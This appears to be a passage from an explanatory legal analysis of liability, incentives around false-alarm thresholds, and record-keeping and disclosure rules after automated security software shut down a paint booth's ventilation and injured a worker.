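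The case would be harder if the factory had bought the security software separately and connected it to an old booth. The booth's maker could say its product had worked as designed. The software company would be liable for any defect in its own product, but it might not have known that its program controlled a fan. The factory could count as the manufacturer of the altered booth if connecting the software was a "substantial modification" under machinery law. That depends on whether the change increased the danger enough to require new protective measures.

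Liability can partly correct the bad incentives in the threshold rule. In the earlier example, a needless shutdown cost the owner $50,000 and other people $450,000, while a justified one averted $1,000,000 of damage. Suppose $150,000 of the other people's loss is injuries and the rest is lost business. If whoever sets the threshold has to pay for the injuries, a false alarm costs that party $200,000, and the threshold rises from 4.8% to about 17%. That is still below the 33% it should be when everyone's losses are counted. Liability corrects nothing if the manufacturer pays the painter while the factory still chooses the threshold, so a sensible contract between them would make the factory share the cost.

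### What an investigator would need

The painter's claim depends on records that she doesn't have. An investigator would want to know:

- what the sensors and the network monitor detected, before the software filtered it;
- the detector's score, the threshold in force, and who last changed it;
- which version of the software was running, and which responses it considered and rejected;
- who sent each command, when it took effect, and whether the clocks in the different devices agreed;
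- whether anyone tried to override the shutdown, and what happened;
- what the painter could see and hear, such as whether an alarm sounded inside the booth.

Records of days without accidents also matter, because a report on one accident can't show how often the software had stopped the fans before. If it had stopped them 30 times that year without hurting anyone, the manufacturer or the factory should have acted before the painter fainted.

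Various laws require parts of this record. The Machinery Regulation requires machines to collect evidence of any intervention in their software, and to log interventions and new versions of safety software, with the log kept for five years. Self-evolving machines must also record how their safety software reached its decisions, and those data must be kept for a year. Cars under UN Regulation 157 record when the system was on, when it signalled the driver to take over and when the driver overrode it. In Germany, the keeper of a driverless vehicle must store data such as its position, software status and commands received from outside whenever an accident, a near miss or an intervention by the supervisor occurs. The Cyber Resilience Act will require products to log security events, but lets users switch the logging off.

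An injured person may still not get the records. Both of the Machinery Regulation's logs exist "exclusively" to show the authorities that the machine complies. It is unclear whether that word would prevent a court from ordering the manufacturer to give the logs to a claimant. Under the Product Liability Directive, a claimant with a plausible case can ask for relevant evidence held by the manufacturer, and if the manufacturer refuses to disclose it, the court presumes that the product is defective.

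But a manufacturer can't disclose records it has already deleted. The painter has three years to sue from the day she knows, or should know, about her injury, the defect and who is responsible. If the booth's software was self-evolving, the record of its decision may lawfully be deleted after one year. Within days of the accident, she or her lawyer should ask the manufacturer and the factory in writing to preserve all evidence, including the contents of the controller's memory.
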